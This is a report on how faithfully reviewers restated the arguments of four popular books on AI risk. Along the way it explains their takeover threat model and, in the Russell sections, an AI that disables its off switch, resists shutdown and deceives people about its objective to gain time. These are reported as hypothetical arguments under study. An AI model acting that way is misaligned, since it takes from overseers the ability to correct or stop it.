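# Popular books on AI risk and how faithfully their arguments were restated

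## Why mass communication of AI risk was distrusted, and the books that attempted it

An AI risk argument holds that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves, and that the loss could be permanent. Most versions go through the same steps. Companies are trying to build a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at almost every mental task. Nobody knows how to specify the goals of such a system reliably. Engineers train a modern AI rather than writing it line by line. They adjust a network of billions of numbers until its behaviour looks right, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the system will pursue in situations that the training left out. So it may pursue goals its makers didn't intend, which researchers call misalignment. It could be dangerous without any malice, because whatever its goal, it would probably get further with more resources and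 with nobody able to switch it off. People may be unable to stop something that out-thinks them. At worst, the result is an existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or through irreversible collapse or oppression.

For years researchers argued about AI risk mostly among themselves. Between 2019 and 2025, four books presented the case to the general public: *Human Compatible*, *The Precipice*, *The Alignment Problem* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Whether readers understood the case is a separate question from whether it is right, since a reader can accept a garbled version of an argument or reject an accurate one.

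There was reason to expect that popular accounts would garble the argument for AI risk, because its steps depend on each other and a short retelling has to leave something out. A retelling that omits the point about goals becomes a story of machines that turn on their makers out of malice. If it omits the point about capability, the danger seems to lie in today's chatbots.

### The fidelity model

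The best-known statement of this worry came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and that counts AI among its main concerns. Kerry Vaughan wrote *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017) for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that does much to coordinate the movement. It begins with the telephone game, in which children whisper a message down a line and it often comes out garbled. If the players wrote the message down, only bad handwriting would spoil it, and if they forwarded an email, the last player would get an exact copy. Vaughan placed methods of communication on a scale of fidelity, meaning how much of the original message survives.

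Vaughan thought that, unlike players in the children's game of telephone, people who are told a complicated idea usually hear the message but miss the context. They come away with a similar idea and mistake it for the original. One version that came back to the movement was that effective altruists care only about interventions backed by randomised trials.

Four factors determine where a channel falls on the scale. Breadth is how many ideas it can convey, and depth is how much nuance it allows for each. Environment is whether the audience is in a setting where people change their minds. Feedback is whether the speaker can adjust the message as misunderstandings appear. A heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four, while a long private conversation does well.

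Vaughan's main example was "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The reasoning is complicated because it depends on who would otherwise have taken the job, what else the donor is good at, and how the job affects the donor's later career. Advocates had set this out in a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page master's thesis. Then they gave interviews, and the press produced headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The articles reached vastly more people than the paper did, and the advocates had expected some distortion in exchange. Vaughan thought the wider reach wasn't worth the distortion. Ideas that spread this way might weaken until they resembled conventional opinion, or might become widely known without becoming any better liked. The Centre, which had once made the mass media a key focus, turned away from them.

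Distrust of mass communication became settled policy. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* classes mass media as low-fidelity and therefore recommends spreading ideas in person, locally and through nuanced research.

The earning-to-give story is weak evidence. Vaughan quoted headlines, which are the most compressed part of any article, and had no data on what readers believed after reading the whole article. The examples also come from charity and careers, so applying them to AI risk is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one, because the argument for AI risk is also a series of qualified steps. Vaughan later added that misunderstandings differ in how much harm they do, which the 2017 post had left out, and that an idea like giving to effective charities is fairly safe to spread even if people get it slightly wrong. It is harder to guess how much harm a garbled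 argument about AI would do.

### Objections from inside the movement

Five years later, a forum member writing as Arepo (2022) complained in *Revisiting EA's media policy* that the effective altruism (EA) movement had adopted media avoidance without ever discussing the downsides. Arepo doubted Vaughan's assumption that distorting an idea makes it worse, and gave two examples from the work of the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer's argument for animal welfare grew into an animal rights movement with a rather different philosophy, and his case for veganism led some people only to eat less meat. Both would count as failures of transmission by Vaughan's standard, but Arepo thought they had done animals a great deal of good.

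Silence also has drawbacks on this account, because when supporters refuse to talk, critics supply more of the coverage. Arepo had been involved with a hotel for effective altruists in Blackpool when a journalist from *The Economist* asked to visit. The hotel withdrew its invitation on a friend's advice. The journalist came anyway, and the hotel turned him away at the door. *The Economist* still ran the story, with a neighbour's complaint about noise instead of an account of the residents' work.

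Arepo also made an observation that applies directly to the books: people who publicly condemn effective altruism mostly have their facts right, but dislike the idea or how its followers act on it. A movement convinced that the media distort its message will be tempted to dismiss these critics as misinformed and ignore their objection.

The replies to Arepo show how little evidence anyone had. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of the thinking about AI risk took shape, defended the caution. He wrote that almost everyone he knew who had given an interview about the community in the past decade regretted it, because journalists had twisted their words. Another commenter thought this exaggerated and recalled a survey, which they could not locate, of people involved in events that journalists had covered: about 20% found the coverage accurate, 60% found minor errors in a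 broadly true story, and 20% found it badly false. A third proposed, half in jest, that the movement toss a coin over every interview request and compare the resulting articles. Nobody seems to have tried this, and people kept arguing from anecdotes.

A campaigner with more than six years' experience of using social media for political causes replied differently, accepting Vaughan's model but arguing that the movement was misapplying it. The campaigner thought the movement should be on Twitter to put forward its own version of its views, even though the site is a poor place for nuance, because the conversation there would carry on without it. Newcomers would then meet what the campaigner called an "almost you", the slightly wrong impression of a person that one gets from a friend of a friend. The campaigner was warier of newspapers, and wanted conversation, books and podcasts to remain the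 movement's main means of communication.

Books and private conversation are therefore both at the good end of the scale. Vaughan put them there too, and when the Centre gave up on mass media, it moved towards books and podcasts, among other things. If the model is right, an argument about AI should survive publication as a book rather well. A book has room for many ideas and their qualifications, and someone who has set aside several evenings to read it is probably readier to reconsider than someone in the middle of an online quarrel. Books are weaker on feedback, because an author can't see when a reader misunderstands a sentence and rephrase it.

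### The four books

| Book | Author | Year | Intended reader | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Compatible* | Stuart Russell, computer scientist | 2019 | General readers, with technical background in appendices | — |
| *The Precipice* | Toby Ord, philosopher | 2020 | General readers, with long notes for specialists | By Arepo's account, organisers give away dozens of copies at effective altruism conferences |
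| *The Alignment Problem* | Brian Christian, science writer | 2020 | General readers, through reporting on researchers and their experiments | — |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI risk researchers | 2025 | The general public and political decision-makers | *New York Times* bestseller; seven translations by June 2026 |

The books differ in focus and in what they propose. Ord treats AI as one threat among several, alongside engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Christian spends much of his book on existing systems that already misbehave. Russell proposes a different way of building AI, in which machines stay uncertain about what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares want the world to stop trying to build superintelligence.

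The last of the four was deliberately written to reach a mass audience. It was written by members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to MIRI (2025), the institute worked mainly on technical research into how to build such machines safely from 2000 to about 2022, then turned to raising the alarm. Its leaders had come to think that the technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they had noticed that the release of ChatGPT made people readier to talk about extinction. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares described a concise book of about 60,000 words for "a broad audience" and asked supporters to order early. His publishers had told him that 10,000 advance orders would give it a good chance of making the bestseller lists.

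*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025 and made the *New York Times* bestseller list. The forum post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* put it seventh in combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth in hardcover nonfiction. These ranks compare the book with its competitors in a particular week and don't show how many copies it sold. By the following March, MIRI (2026) reported that the book had also appeared on the best-of-2025 lists of *The New Yorker*, *The Guardian* and Audible, and that Representative Brad Sherman had held up a copy at a congressional hearing in January. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists editions in Spanish, Italian, Bulgarian, Dutch, Korean, Portuguese and Japanese, with German and Mandarin expected later in the year. On the book's first anniversary, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien,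 2026) offered 1,000 free e-books. MIRI reported that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it brought in.

Reviewers disagreed about the book. David Shariatmadari, in *The Guardian*, thought that anyone who cares about the future should read its arguments, and Tom Whipple of *The Times* found its claims credible and hoped they were wrong. Adam Becker wrote in *The Atlantic* that its authors were earnest and "just wrong". Jacob Aron, in *New Scientist*, found the book extremely readable but its argument fatally flawed, while Stephen Marche, in *The New York Times*, likened it to a Scientology manual. These verdicts don't show how well each reviewer understood the book. Whipple and Becker could have taken the same argument from it and disagreed only about whether to believe it.

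The evidence of the book's influence is weaker. MIRI said several members of Congress had credited the book with affecting their thinking, and that strangers and friends now seemed more aware of the issue. MIRI is an interested party, though it added that the effect on policy remained to be seen.

### A long text that people meet in short form

Vaughan's scale ranks channels as if each worked alone, but a book rarely does. In his announcement, Soares wrote that 20,000 advance orders would be "a big deal". A few months after publication, MIRI counted millions of views of its authors' interviews and appearances. One person can account for several views, and advance orders are only part of sales, but the gap is wide enough to show that far more people met the argument through someone talking about the book than through the book itself.

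Many people will have seen only the book's title, and readers treat its six words as a summary of the 60,000 inside. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) called the book "self-explanatorily titled" when he announced a talk by Soares in Austin. Jeremy Williams (2026), in *Book review*, had no plans to read it, and his first remark about it is that the title is hyperbolic. LessWrong users saw the problem before publication. They argued at length about the cover below Soares's announcement, and one of them reasoned that the title and cover matter almost as much as the content, because nobody reads a book they never pick up.

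Short summaries by other people leave out the book's reasoning, even when the source isn't hostile. On its page for the British edition of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Penguin tells buyers that superintelligence would be "a global suicide bomb" and that the facts are simple. The Center for AI Safety's *Why "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" matters* describes the book in one sentence, as a distillation of decades of research on why building superintelligence would lead to human extinction. Neither format has room for the argument, since the publisher's page is meant to sell the book and the reading list has only a line for it.

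Vaughan gave a long personal conversation as an example of a high-fidelity channel, but that works only if one of the speakers can explain the subject in detail. One commenter under Soares's announcement had not followed AI for years and could not understand why a friend was terrified of it. The friend had conveyed the alarm without the argument behind it, and had mentioned the book, so the commenter came looking for it. MIRI tried to combine the book with conversation. Its *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* offered reading groups discussion questions, help in running the groups and possibly free copies, which would supply some of the feedback that print lacks.

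For 2026, however, MIRI expected to produce less new material of its own and to spend more effort helping third parties raise the alarm with their own audiences, since people seemed more receptive when they heard about the problem from a source they already trusted. By the summer a video channel, Rational Animations, had turned the book's tenth chapter into a film. Such retellings reach people who would never have opened the book, but each one also adds a step, as in Vaughan's game, at which the argument can be distorted.

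## What counts as a faithful restatement

A restatement is a reviewer's or reader's account, in their own words, of what a book claims. It differs from their verdict on the book, although reviews mix the two freely, sometimes within a sentence. Fidelity means how closely a restatement keeps the content of the original claim. Showing that a restatement distorts an argument therefore requires first establishing what the argument was.

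Whether a restatement is faithful doesn't depend on whether the original claim is true. If a book claimed that the moon is hollow, a reviewer who reported that claim would be faithful, but one who softened it out of kindness, writing that the book raises questions about the moon's density, would not.

A faithful restatement doesn't require agreement either. People often mistake persuasion, awareness and enjoyment of the writing for signs that a message got through. Somebody who becomes frightened of AI after hearing that chatbots secretly resent their users has been persuaded, but by a claim that none of the four books makes. Awareness is even weaker evidence, since anyone who has glanced at the cover of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has some. Surveys of belief change mostly measure persuasion and awareness. In *The end is nigh*, a review for *The Spectator*, James Ball (2025) wrote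 that that book's parables had "all the verve and depth of a school play about road safety". A reader could share that opinion and still summarise every parable correctly.

### How researchers measure misreporting

Medical researchers have studied two similar problems: how news stories change the findings of scientific papers, and how often scholars misstate the works they cite.

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) investigated where exaggerated health news comes from. They compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011 with the scientific paper behind each one and the 668 news stories that followed. They looked for advice to readers that was more direct than the paper's, correlations restated as causes, and conclusions about people that went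 beyond what the paper had drawn from animals, cells or simulations.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it, if the release did | News stories containing it, if the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causes inferred from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from non-human studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

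Most of the exaggeration was already in the press releases, which scientists normally approve before they go out, though journalists usually get the blame. The study is observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, but journalists rely on them heavily enough to make it likely. A book's title, publisher's page and author interviews work much like press releases, so when a reviewer overstates a book's claim, it is worth checking whether this promotional material overstated it first.

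The method carries over fairly well to books. Sumner and colleagues used the original paper as their baseline without assuming that it was right, and noted that many papers already exaggerate. They graded causal statements on a seven-point scale that ranks "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" below "can increase" and "can increase" below "increases", so changing one word could change the grade. They took a story's main causal claim from its title and first two sentences, but searched the whole text for caveats and recorded those separately. When two people coded the same material, they agreed 91% of the time. The group later studied press releases from prominent journals in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016). Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the original comparison on research from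 2014 and 2015 in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*.

Caveats were rare in the 2011 releases, presumably because scientists and press officers fear that journalists won't run a hedged story. The 2014 study found no sign that caveats reduce coverage. Of the releases that put a caveat on a causal claim, 69% got coverage, against 51% of those that didn't, though the numbers were small and the gap could be chance.

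Scholars misstate their sources too, even when they write for colleagues in their own field. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies that had checked some 32,000 "quotations", meaning claims that a writer attributes to a source. They estimated that 16.9% were wrong, and that 8.0% of all quotations were major errors, in which the source doesn't support the claim at all. One writer stated that immediate memory survives intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mention the syndrome. A minor error is more like writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate hasn't improved since the 1980s.

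These rates depend heavily on how errors are counted. Ten years earlier, Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, put the total at 25.4%. The later study counted errors against all the quotations, not just against the works cited. Applied to the older set of studies, this method gave 17.0%, so the drop is not clear evidence of progress. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, also counted per quotation and got a lower rate than earlier reviews. Mogull separated content errors from source errors, such as citing an article that only repeats somebody else's finding.

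A citation usually covers a single statement, while a review restates a whole book, so these percentages can't be directly compared with a score for a newspaper. But if specialists writing for specialists get about one citation in six wrong, an isolated error in a magazine review is poor evidence that the mass media are unusually bad at restating arguments.

### Five parts and three marks

The following sections use a standard developed for this report. It draws on both lines of research, but nobody has validated it. It divides a book's claim into five parts: the conclusion (what the author says will or could happen), the conditions (the circumstances in which it would happen), the confidence (how sure the author is), the reasons (the steps of the argument), and the remedy (what the author wants people to do about it).

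Each part of a claim is marked as kept, omitted or altered. A part is omitted if the restatement leaves it out without putting anything false in its place, and altered if the restatement replaces it with something that the book doesn't say, or denies.

Omissions and misstatements need separate counts because a thousand-word review has to leave out most of a sixty-thousand-word book. A combined count would mostly measure length, and newspapers would do worse than forum essays simply because they have less room. Misstatements are also harder for readers to catch, because someone who has heard the wrong reasons has no cause to check the book, while someone who has heard none can notice the gap and look for them.

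The line between omission and alteration isn't always clear, since leaving out a word can change what the rest of a sentence means. Without "might", "wine might increase cancer risk" becomes a stronger claim, which Sumner and colleagues would have coded as an exaggeration if the original paper had kept the "might". Conditional claims are especially easy to change this way. "If A happens, B follows" doesn't mean that A will happen, so a retelling that drops the "if" turns the claim into a forecast. A missing part is therefore marked as omitted if the shortened version contains only claims found in the book, and as altered if the cut has produced a new claim.

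### Hard cases

A restatement is fully faithful if it keeps the argument's reasons, even if the reviewer is hostile. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), thinks that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes its case less well than its authors' old blog posts did, and advises newcomers to read those instead. Yet Collier's account of the chapters on why current safety plans would fail includes the whole argument: people solve hard technical problems by learning from their mistakes, but humanity will get only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence, so it will almost certainly fail. Collier then attacks this argument.

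An admirer of the book can also restate it unfaithfully. Suppose an enthusiast buys copies for friends and tells them the book proves that machines will come to hate us. The AI that the book warns about doesn't hate anyone; it kills people because they are of no use to its goals. The enthusiast has kept the book's conclusion but changed the reasons for it, so the restatement is unfaithful despite the good intentions.

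Some summaries are accurate but leave out the reasons. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence description of the book keeps the conclusion, human extinction, and the condition that somebody builds the AI. It refers to the book's reasons without giving any. Nothing in it is false, so it counts as having no alterations, but a person who knew only that sentence couldn't tell a good objection to the book from a bad one. A restatement can therefore score no alterations and still convey hardly any of the argument.

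The hardest case is also in Collier's review. Collier argues that the book's reasoning depends on a discontinuity, or "fast takeoff", meaning a sudden jump in AI ability rather than steady improvement through many intermediate systems. If AI improves steadily, researchers can test their safety methods on a series of systems, each a little stronger than the last. What they learn from today's models stays useful, and humanity gets many attempts instead of one. So the claim that there is only one attempt seems to depend on a sudden jump. By Collier's account, the book discusses this idea in two sentences of its introduction and never defends it. Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of the review, said that his arguments don't depend on a sudden jump at all.

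Whether Collier has misread the book depends on whether the claim is about what the book argues or what its argument needs. Writing that the book *argues* for a sudden jump would alter it, since on Collier's own evidence it barely does. The claim that its argument *needs* a sudden jump may be mistaken, but quoting the book can't settle that, because the dispute is about logic. Collier mostly writes about what the argument needs, calls one of the premises "implicit", and reports Yudkowsky's denial. That makes the point a criticism, which the yardstick isn't meant to score. Collier comes closer to misstating the argument in writing that fast takeoff is "central to their belief" that extinction is nearly inevitable, because this describes what two people think when one of them has said otherwise.

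### Why the author shouldn't be the judge

One could let the authors settle such disputes. The ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed on the website Econlib (2011), is based on roughly this idea. To pass, a person has to state a view so well that the people who hold it accept the speaker as one of their own. In the original Turing test, a judge talks to a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Caplan replaced the machine with an ideological opponent. Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but not vice versa. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to bet against him. Caplan would join five liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

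Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) tested the idea experimentally in *The Ideological Turing Test*. They recruited 600 people on opposite sides of Brexit, Covid-19 vaccination or veganism. Each wrote three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated the reasons without knowing which side had written them. An imitation passed if people who held the view agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with their own side's reasons. About 54% of the imitations passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. So people can often say what the other side would say, even on subjects that make them angry. Participants who reported reading more about the topic, or arguing about it more often, did no better.

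The researchers removed the insults before the rating began. One participant had called vaccine refusers idiots who think they will become magnetic, and the raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic". Anyone scoring a hostile review also has to remove the insults, then check whether the book's author makes the remaining claim.

Noah Smith, on the blog Noahpinion (2014), doubted that passing the test shows understanding. He copied an answer about Austrian economics from its supporters' website, admitted he had no idea what it meant, and bet that a lightly reworded version could fool those supporters. He also thought that people mostly bring up the test to make critics argue on the other side's terms. Parroting is less of a problem for fidelity than for understanding, because someone can repeat an argument perfectly without understanding it. But the possibility of parroting is a good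 reason to give little weight to a review that only strings together quotations.

For judging books, the bigger weakness is who does the judging. Brand and colleagues' raters said how strongly they agreed with a reason, not whether it represented their side accurately. Non-vegans gave even other non-vegans' reasons an average rating of only 4.49 out of 7. When vegans imitated non-vegans, 71% of their reasons met that low standard, but raters outright agreed with only 32%.

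A restatement of a book is faithful if it matches what the text says, whether or not the author accepts it. Authors have a stake in the result, and may reject an accurate summary because it exposes a gap or accept a loose one because it flatters them. They also remember what they meant, which can differ from what they wrote. If Yudkowsky decided whether Collier had restated his book faithfully, Collier would lose regardless of what the book says. An author's later remarks can help with an ambiguous passage but can't override a clear one.

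### One review, scored in full

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, is hostile from the headline on. Its first paragraph says the authors believe AI research "will inevitably produce superintelligent machines" and that these "will inevitably kill everyone". The book's thesis is the conditional claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques, everyone dies. Many people stop reading a review after the first paragraph, so that paragraph gets its own column of marks.

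| Part of the claim | First paragraph | Whole review |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Kept | Kept |
| Conditions | Altered | Omitted |
| Confidence | Kept | Kept |
| Reasons | Omitted | Kept |
| Remedy | Omitted | Altered |

The conclusion is that everyone dies, and Reason never softens it.

Whether Reason kept the claim's conditions is harder to judge. Its word "inevitably" has some basis, because Yudkowsky and Soares do expect superintelligence to arrive. Another critical review, *Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty*, quotes the book's fifth page: "Superintelligent AI will predictably be developed at some point." But something predictable on the present course can still be avoidable, and they wrote the book to get people to change course. Read alone, Reason's first paragraph therefore alters the condition. Later paragraphs mostly correct this by reporting that Yudkowsky and Soares want governments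 to halt the research, which would make little sense if they thought superintelligence was coming regardless. A reader who gets that far can work out that "inevitably" means "if the research goes on". Reason never states the restriction to present techniques. It mentions that companies grow AI systems through training, but as a step in the argument and not as a limit on the claim. The remaining fault is therefore an omission, though another scorer might keep the harsher mark because Reason never retracts "inevitably".

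The authors are sure of the outcome but not of the date. In the book's online supplement, the page *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* points out that the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, couldn't have added that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. The authors consider the date a hard call and don't predict it. Reason reports their certainty, quotes them as calling their conclusion an "easy call", and gives no date. A review that said they predicted extinction by a particular year would be faithful only if the book contained that prediction.

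The best part of Reason's restatement is its one-paragraph summary of the reasons. It says computers will overtake people because they run faster, forget nothing, and can duplicate and redesign themselves. Because engineers train these systems instead of programming them, nobody can fully specify their goals. Goals that differ even slightly from human ones will lead a superintelligence to alien outcomes, and it will eliminate people who interfere. That last step is slightly inaccurate. In the chapter that Collier describes, people are in danger even if they don't interfere, because keeping them alive isn't the most efficient way to serve an alien purpose. Reason's next paragraph restores this point by calling the machine an "indifferent optimizer".

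The rebuttal is less careful. The reviewer says the authors assume that any system too complex to analyse completely must be dangerous, and replies that people have always grown crops and run markets without fully understanding them. Reason's own summary, which is about machines that out-think people and pursue goals of their own, doesn't need so broad a premise. The word "assume" signals that the reviewer is reconstructing a premise, so this belongs with the criticism rather than the summary, but a hurried reader could easily think the premise is stated in the book.

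Reason's restatement of the remedy is a close call. The details that can be checked against Collier's review are correct. Both report that nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without outside monitoring. Reason also quotes the book's own words on "conventional airstrikes" against rogue data centres. But it introduces the list by saying that all AI research must stop immediately, while the authors want to stop only the work that leads towards superintelligence. Most of the remedy survives, but the restatement is marked "altered" because it broadens the scope.

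Ball's review in *The Spectator* is just as hostile but makes a different mistake. It restates the book's claim as a warning that AI will kill everyone unless people quickly stop its current development, which keeps the condition that Reason's first paragraph lost. But Ball also complains that the book skips over why safeguards would fail and why people would necessarily die. Collier, who also criticizes the book, describes two chapters on why existing plans for safe AI won't work and a whole chapter on why a superintelligence would kill people. That chapter answers five objections, including that humans might be useful to the machine or might make good pets. Ball could have called these chapters unconvincing, but saying the explanations are missing is false, so the review altered the book's reasons rather than merely omitting them. Ball's complaint that the book skips the route to such an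 AI has more support, since Collier found only two sentences on how the leap would happen.

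## How reviewers restated the explanations in Human Compatible and The Alignment Problem

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* both explain that a machine can do harm by pursuing a goal people gave it that poorly describes what they want. This can happen even if nothing malfunctions and the machine doesn't dislike anyone. Russell derives this explanation from a theory of intelligence, while Christian reaches it through stories about existing software, and this difference affected what reviewers repeated.

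### Russell's argument, step by step

Russell starts from a definition that researchers have used since the field began: a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Machines have no objectives of their own, so engineers build an optimiser and give it one. Russell calls this the standard model and finds it well outside AI too. Control engineers design jumbo jet systems to minimise a cost function, and statisticians design learning algorithms to minimise an expected loss. In each case, a person decides beforehand what counts as a good result, and nothing in the system changes that decision.

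People can't write down what they want completely and correctly. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found out too late that this included his food and his family. Russell credits the point to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really desire. A superintelligent system asked to cure cancer as fast as possible might give everyone tumours, because that is the quickest way to run the trials. A machine told to reverse ocean acidification might set off a reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. Both plans achieve the stated objective, which doesn't include protecting the things they destroy.

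Adding conditions to a goal helps less than one might hope. A self-driving car that must reach the airport as fast as possible within the speed limit will still swerve through traffic and brake as hard as it can. Engineers can find such faults in a car using simulators and test drives, but they have no equivalent way to test a superintelligent system that acts on the whole world before it is put to use.

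Russell answers the suggestion that we could just turn the machine off by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A machine that is meant to fetch coffee and can predict the results of its actions will predict that it can't do so once it is switched off, so its plan will include disabling the switch. The same holds for a machine that is curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi, so nobody has to build in a survival instinct. Money and computing power are also useful for nearly any goal. The best plan might even include deceiving people about the objective to gain time, which Russell says wouldn't be malicious.

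His remedy is to stop giving machines a fixed objective. He states it as three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

"Preferences" here covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. A machine built this way has a reason to ask permission and accept correction, because a person's objection is evidence about what it is trying to achieve.

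### The off switch in numbers

Russell makes the last point precise with a small game. A robot called Robbie could book a hotel for its owner, Harriet, but doesn't know how much she would like it. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Robbie can book at once, drop the plan, or explain it and let Harriet switch the robot off if she dislikes the idea.

Booking at once is worth the average of the range, which is +10. Dropping the plan is worth 0. If Robbie waits, there is a 40% chance that the hotel has a negative value, since the negative stretch covers 40 of the 100 points. Harriet then switches Robbie off and the result is 0. There is a 60% chance that the value is positive, in which case she lets the booking go ahead, and it is worth +30 on average, halfway between 0 and 60. So waiting is worth

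0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18.

That is 8 better than booking at once. The gain comes entirely from Harriet preventing bad bookings, which had a 40% chance of happening and an average loss of 20.

If Robbie is instead certain that the hotel is worth +10, asking Harriet can't improve on that. If there is any chance that she will switch Robbie off anyway, asking is worth less than 10. Robbie then has the same reason as the coffee machine, which also has a fixed objective, to put the switch out of her reach.

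Russell himself sets limits on this deference. He says Robbie should defer less to somebody who often chooses badly, such as a two-year-old alone in a self-driving car. In the hotel example, if Harriet makes the wrong choice with the same probability p whatever the hotel is worth, waiting is worth 18 − 26p, so booking at once is better when she is wrong more than about 31% of the time. Robbie can also learn the wrong thing if it starts out certain that Harriet values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, when the true figure is 12. However long it watches her, it will never learn the true figure, and will instead become sure that the value is 25 cents and stop asking permission. Russell advises never ruling out a possible preference in advance, but admits that he knows of no working robot that manages this.

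### Which steps survived

An extract from Russell's sixth chapter, published in *IEEE Spectrum* as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, shows how much of his argument fits into a short piece. Its opening paragraph states the central problem: machines pursue a fixed objective that people specify, people can't specify it correctly, and nobody can foresee the harm that follows when such a machine acts worldwide with superhuman ability. The extract also explains why the off switch won't work. It leaves out King Midas and the three principles, and it ends by calling for a replacement for the standard model without saying what it should be. Since Russell's own short version omits the remedy, it isn't a serious fault when a newspaper column does too.

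Six reviews and responses can be compared with *Human Compatible* step by step. The longest is Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Human Compatible* (2020), on Slate Star Codex, a blog with many readers in AI safety. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has written her own book on AI, argued against Russell in a *New York Times* opinion piece, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019). Kanta Dihal, who led a Cambridge project on how people tell stories about AI, reviewed the book for *Physics Today* in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (2020). Gilbey (2019), who teaches computer science, wrote a piece also titled *Human Compatible* for *Times Higher Education*. The other two were for general audiences. Vernon's *AI and forgetting being human* appeared in the *Church Times*, and The Next Web's *Human Compatible* (2020) appeared on a technology news site.

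| Reviewer | The harm comes from a goal that people supplied | Almost any goal gives a reason to resist being switched off | The remedy is uncertainty about what people want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| The Next Web | Kept | Omitted | Kept |
| Mitchell | Kept | Omitted | Omitted |
| Dihal | Altered | Omitted | Omitted |
| Gilbey | Altered | Omitted | Omitted |
| Vernon | Omitted | Omitted | Altered |

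Reviewers handled the off-switch step worst, with five of the six leaving it out. The omission matters because "just unplug it" is what most people think of first. Someone who read only those five reviews would learn that the machine is dangerous in some way, but not why its owners couldn't turn it off.

Alexander, the only reviewer who kept this step, got it wrong at first. Summarizing Russell's replies to easy solutions, he writes that a "truly malicious" AI would hide its malice and stop people from disabling it. Russell's point is that no malice is needed. A few paragraphs later Alexander gives the right reason, using the example of a paperclip-making machine that resists being switched off because that would mean fewer paperclips. The review as a whole therefore keeps the argument, but a reader who stopped after the first version would come away with the film plot about malicious AI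 that Russell was trying to get rid of. Some reviewers of the 2025 book had trouble with the same distinction.

Alexander's account of the remedy is the best of the six. In his example, a robot starts turning his dog into paperclips, he shouts and lunges for the switch, and the robot treats the lunge as evidence that it has misjudged what he wants. It stays still because being switched off now serves its goal better than continuing. He also reports the unsolved problem of preferences that the robot never considered, using Russell's example of a person who values paperclips differently on weekdays and at weekends. He is open about having skipped the mathematics.

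Dihal's error is the smallest but perhaps the most damaging. She quotes Russell's definition of a *beneficial* machine, one whose actions we can expect to achieve *our* objectives, as his definition of intelligence, and warns that it may cause head-scratching. His definition of an intelligent machine comes two pages earlier and is almost identical, except that the objectives are the machine's. Dihal is right that the quoted sentence would be a strange definition of intelligence, but her reading loses the distinction Russell's complaint depends on. He argues that the field has built machines that fit the definition of intelligent while hoping for beneficial ones. If the two definitions were the same, any intelligent machine would be beneficial and the problem the book addresses would not exist.

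In Gilbey's version, the question is whether an artificial intelligence will support humanity's ambitions or "inevitably focus on reinforcing its own goals" and so out-evolve us. This replaces the problem of a badly written instruction with that of a machine whose will competes with ours. Russell's wording is partly to blame, as the exaggerated press releases were in the cases Sumner and colleagues studied. He explains early on that machines have no objectives of their own, but spends the rest of the book contrasting "their objectives" with "our objectives", and a reader who has forgotten the explanation will take the contrast literally.

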